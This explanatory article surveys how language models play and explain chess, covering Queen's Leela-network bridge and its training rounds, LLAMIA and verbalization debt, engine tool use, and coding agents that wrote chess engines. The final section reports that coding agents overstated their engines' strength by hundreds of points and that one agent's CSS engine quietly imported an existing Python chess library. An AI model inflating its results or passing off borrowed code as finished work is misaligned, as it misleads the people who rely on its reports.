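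The amount of training text mattered more than the size of the model. Accuracy before reinforcement learning was about 20% with 8,000 analyses, 30% with 16,000 and 41% with 39,000. Doubling the model to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy only to 42.2%. On expert puzzles, accuracy fell from 26% to 22% after reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written analyses of hard puzzles often miss the real reason a move works, but the drop is only four puzzles and could be chance.

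C1's skill at puzzles did not carry over to whole games. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* reports that C1 lost all 32 games against engines and avoided a mistake in only 38.8% of ordinary positions.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that a model trained first to name the best move, and then with reinforcement learning, played best but gave reasoning inconsistent with its moves. A model trained on sequences of several moves played about as well, and its reasoning matched its moves.

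### How Queen reads a Leela network

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, who built Queen, started with a network that already plays well. Queen has three parts:

- Leela's BT5 network, with 240 million parameters, reads the position and produces a list of numbers for each square in each of its layers.
- SmolLM3-3B, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and little or no special chess training, writes the text.
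- A bridge of about 470 million parameters carries information from Leela's network to the language model.

The bridge uses cross-attention, in which each token of the text takes information from the 64 squares in Leela's network instead of from other tokens of the text. The researchers inserted 16 of these blocks between the layers of the language model, so earlier layers of the text model read earlier layers of Leela's. Each block changes the language model's activations x as follows:

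x′ = x + tanh(α) × (information from the squares)

The gate α is a learned number that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) = 0, the new blocks don't change the language model's output at first. As training moves α away from 0, more information about the board reaches the language model. At α = 0.5, for example, the multiplier tanh(α) is about 0.46.

The language model doesn't initially know what Leela's numbers mean. The researchers therefore trained the bridge on questions whose answers a program could compute, while keeping both original networks fixed. They also gave the language model a new token for each square and each kind of piece. The questions came in four stages:

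| Stage | Example | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces on the current board | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Moves on the current board | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Pieces after one to eight given moves | Which pieces are on the fourth row after White's bishop goes to h4? | 99.97% |
| Moves after one to eight given moves | Which pieces attack or defend d5 after White's pawn goes from e3 to e4? | 96.07% |

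Leela's network receives only the current position, so in the last two stages the connected model has to work out the later board itself.

### Seven rounds of merged analysis

Queen's developers next paid $652 for GPT-5.6 Sol, at low reasoning effort, to analyse 15,000 positions as examples of explanations. They discarded analyses whose recommended move was illegal or a mistake, then trained the model on most of the remaining 8,602. This first version was rated 1782.

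Seven rounds of further training followed. Each round used about 400,000 starting positions and worked like this:

1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three bad, its own choice replaces the worst.
2. The model analyses the position after each of the three moves.
3. If one of these new analyses recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position, up to five times. This finds positions that are just beyond the model's ability but whose successors are not.
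4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the starting position, with instructions to add no chess ideas of its own.
5. Stockfish compares the old and new lines of play where they first differ. If the new line is better there, the explanation becomes training data.

The merged explanation recommends the move that leaves the opponent worst off, which is also how Stockfish's search chooses moves. If the three resulting positions are worth −2.25, +0.30 and +1.00 pawns to the opponent, the first move is best and the starting position is worth +2.25. Queen learns to write the merged explanation directly from the starting position, so it needs no search when it plays. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning to predict the results of its own search. Unlike AlphaZero, which had no outside teacher, Queen relies on Stockfish to correct and filter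 its training data throughout.

The developers also tried a version whose first explanations came from a program instead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The program searched for good lines and described them with fixed phrases about features such as pawn structure and king safety.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 | 2539 | 2434 | 2559 | 2697 |
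| Version started with program-written text | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 | | | | |

Strong play therefore did not require explanations from a frontier model. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so the rating of 2697, which corresponds to about 22 points under the Elo formula, has a margin of error of roughly 160 rating points. The total gain of 915 points is too large to be chance, though the dip after five rounds could easily be.

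### What happens without Leela's network

To find out how much the Leela network contributes, Bhaskar and colleagues removed it and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead. In another test, they kept the network but skipped the question training. They made both comparisons before the seven rounds, because the rounds are expensive:

| Version before the seven rounds | Rating | Tactical puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
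|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Without the question training | 514 | 1.3% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 1782 with Leela's network and 514 without it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) instead subtracts 514 from 2697 and reports that removing the engine lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points. That difference also includes the gains from seven rounds of training, which the version without Leela's network never received.

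The 514 is also imprecise, because the researchers assigned it to models that lost all 32 games, including C1. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, so even a player rated 1500 would be expected to score only about 0.6 points in those games. The puzzle results are better evidence that the network matters. They also show that the network didn't help the language model until the question training taught it to read the network's activations.

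Leela's network is stronger alone than inside Queen. Novaknown gives the network's rating alone in the paper as 2987, which is 290 points above Queen and means an expected score of 84% against Queen. Bhaskar and colleagues regard this gap as a form of "verbalization debt", the loss from having to express an expert network's knowledge in language.

They also checked whether Queen simply copies Leela's preferred move and adds an explanation. In 1,000 positions where at least five moves were nearly as good as the best one, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. Queen is therefore not an exact copy, but an imperfect copy would also differ most often in positions like these. The test doesn't show how often the two disagree when only one move works.

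### How good are Queen's explanations?

Queen is better at choosing a move than at explaining it. Its first move avoided a mistake in 91.6% of tactical puzzles, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When every move in the predicted line had to be free of mistakes, Queen's lead narrowed, with 68.8% against Gemini's 66.9%. This may be because Leela's network is given only the starting position, so it helps less with later moves.

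GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, graded the explanations from 1 to 5 with Stockfish's best lines as a reference:

| Model | Moves and variations | Chess concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The middle column, conceptual coherence, measures whether ideas such as forks and pins are really on the board. On this scale, 3 means an explanation is generally correct but contains serious errors, and 2 means it is mostly false ideas, so Queen's 2.76 is a poor score. One of Queen's published explanations says that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, although black knights start on b8 and g8.

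The training method makes such errors hard to remove. Stockfish checks the moves and evaluations in the training data but not the prose, so a false idea can pass from one round to the next. The grades are also uncertain, because Sol judged its own explanations along with the others and no chess players took part.

### LLAMIA and the cost of using words

*Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the idea of verbalization debt in chess and measured it more directly. Its model, LLAMIA, connects Leela's BT4 network to a Qwen3 model with up to 14 billion parameters. A small network converts the activations of Leela's next-to-last layer into 32 tokens and inserts them into the text. LLAMIA can request these tokens for the current position or a hypothetical one, along with a written summary of Leela's best moves and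 their evaluations.

The researchers trained a second model in the same way but gave it only the written summary. The gap between the two is what they call the debt:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with Leela as a tool | Text-only twin | LLAMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting moves by people rated 1100 to 1900 | 28% | 45% | 45% | 53% |
| Ranking puzzles by difficulty (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
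| Ranking puzzles by how much people like them (correlation) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Commentary on whole games (graded 0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The two trained versions differed much less at solving puzzles, where LLAMIA scored 91.5% and the other scored 88.5%. A written list of good moves is nearly enough for choosing a move, but not for judging what people will find interesting.

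The improvement depends on what the extra tokens contain. Filling the 32 token positions with the output of a different board-reading network removed most of the gain. But the written summary given to the comparison model covered only the top moves, so part of that model's shortfall may come from the missing information rather than the use of words. Giving it the evaluation of every legal move would make the comparison stricter. The paper also reports some results inconsistently across tables, such as 0.67 and 0.71 for LLAMIA's difficulty score, though these discrepancies are smaller than the gaps between the models.

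Twelve players rated at least 1700 preferred LLAMIA's commentary to its twin's in 72% of 180 comparisons. The players' preferences matter because a language model graded the commentary in the table, and both versions had been trained to earn high grades of that kind.

The two papers use "verbalization debt" for different quantities. For LLAMIA, it is the difference between two language models, one of which receives Leela's activations. For Queen, it is the rating difference between a language model and the Leela network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues could not test LLAMIA themselves because its developers had not released it.

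### Calling an engine

A language model can use an engine as a tool without new training. In the tests by Harini S I and colleagues, GPT-5 could query Leela about any position and receive its five best moves, their evaluations and the likely continuations. The table above shows that access to Leela helped a lot with predicting human moves and writing commentary.

The researchers left out GPT-5's puzzle score with the tool because they considered it "uninterpretable". A model that repeats Leela's first choice at every step would solve nearly all the puzzles without any chess skill. A rating from full games would likewise mostly measure the engine and the language model's ability to call it and copy its answer correctly.

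Tasks where the engine's best move is not the answer show more about the language model. To predict what a person rated 1100 will play, for example, the model has to decide when to ignore the engine's advice. Stockfish's choices matched 39% of the human moves in this test. GPT-5 with Leela matched 45%, so it probably did more than copy Leela, but the Maia networks did better, at 52%. The text-only version of LLAMIA followed Leela's first choice in 62% to 76% of cases, depending on the task.

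### Writing an engine

A language model can also write its own engine. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex build 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages between February and April 2026. The instructions did not specify algorithms, so the agents chose standard methods such as alpha-beta search, then wrote and tested the code. One common test counts the positions reachable in a fixed number of half-moves, which should give 20 after one half-move from the start of a game and 400 after two.

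The strongest engines were all written in widely used compiled languages such as C and Rust, and reached ratings of about 1900 to 2100 against a fixed set of opponents. These ratings are not anchored to Lichess, so we can't tell from them whether the engines would beat the language models that play by writing moves. Building an engine typically cost an estimated $2 to $30 in a common language and $60 to $480 in a more difficult one.

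These ratings measure the finished programs. The language model doesn't run during a game, so it never has to track the board or choose a move. It contributes knowledge of how to program an engine, and a model could have that knowledge and still play chess badly.

The agents typically overestimated their engines' strength by 200 to 1,100 points, because they played too few test games and gave the engines too little time per move. A few engines also relied on someone else's chess code. Early drafts of one engine, which was supposed to use the web-styling language CSS, imported an existing Python library to do the chess work.
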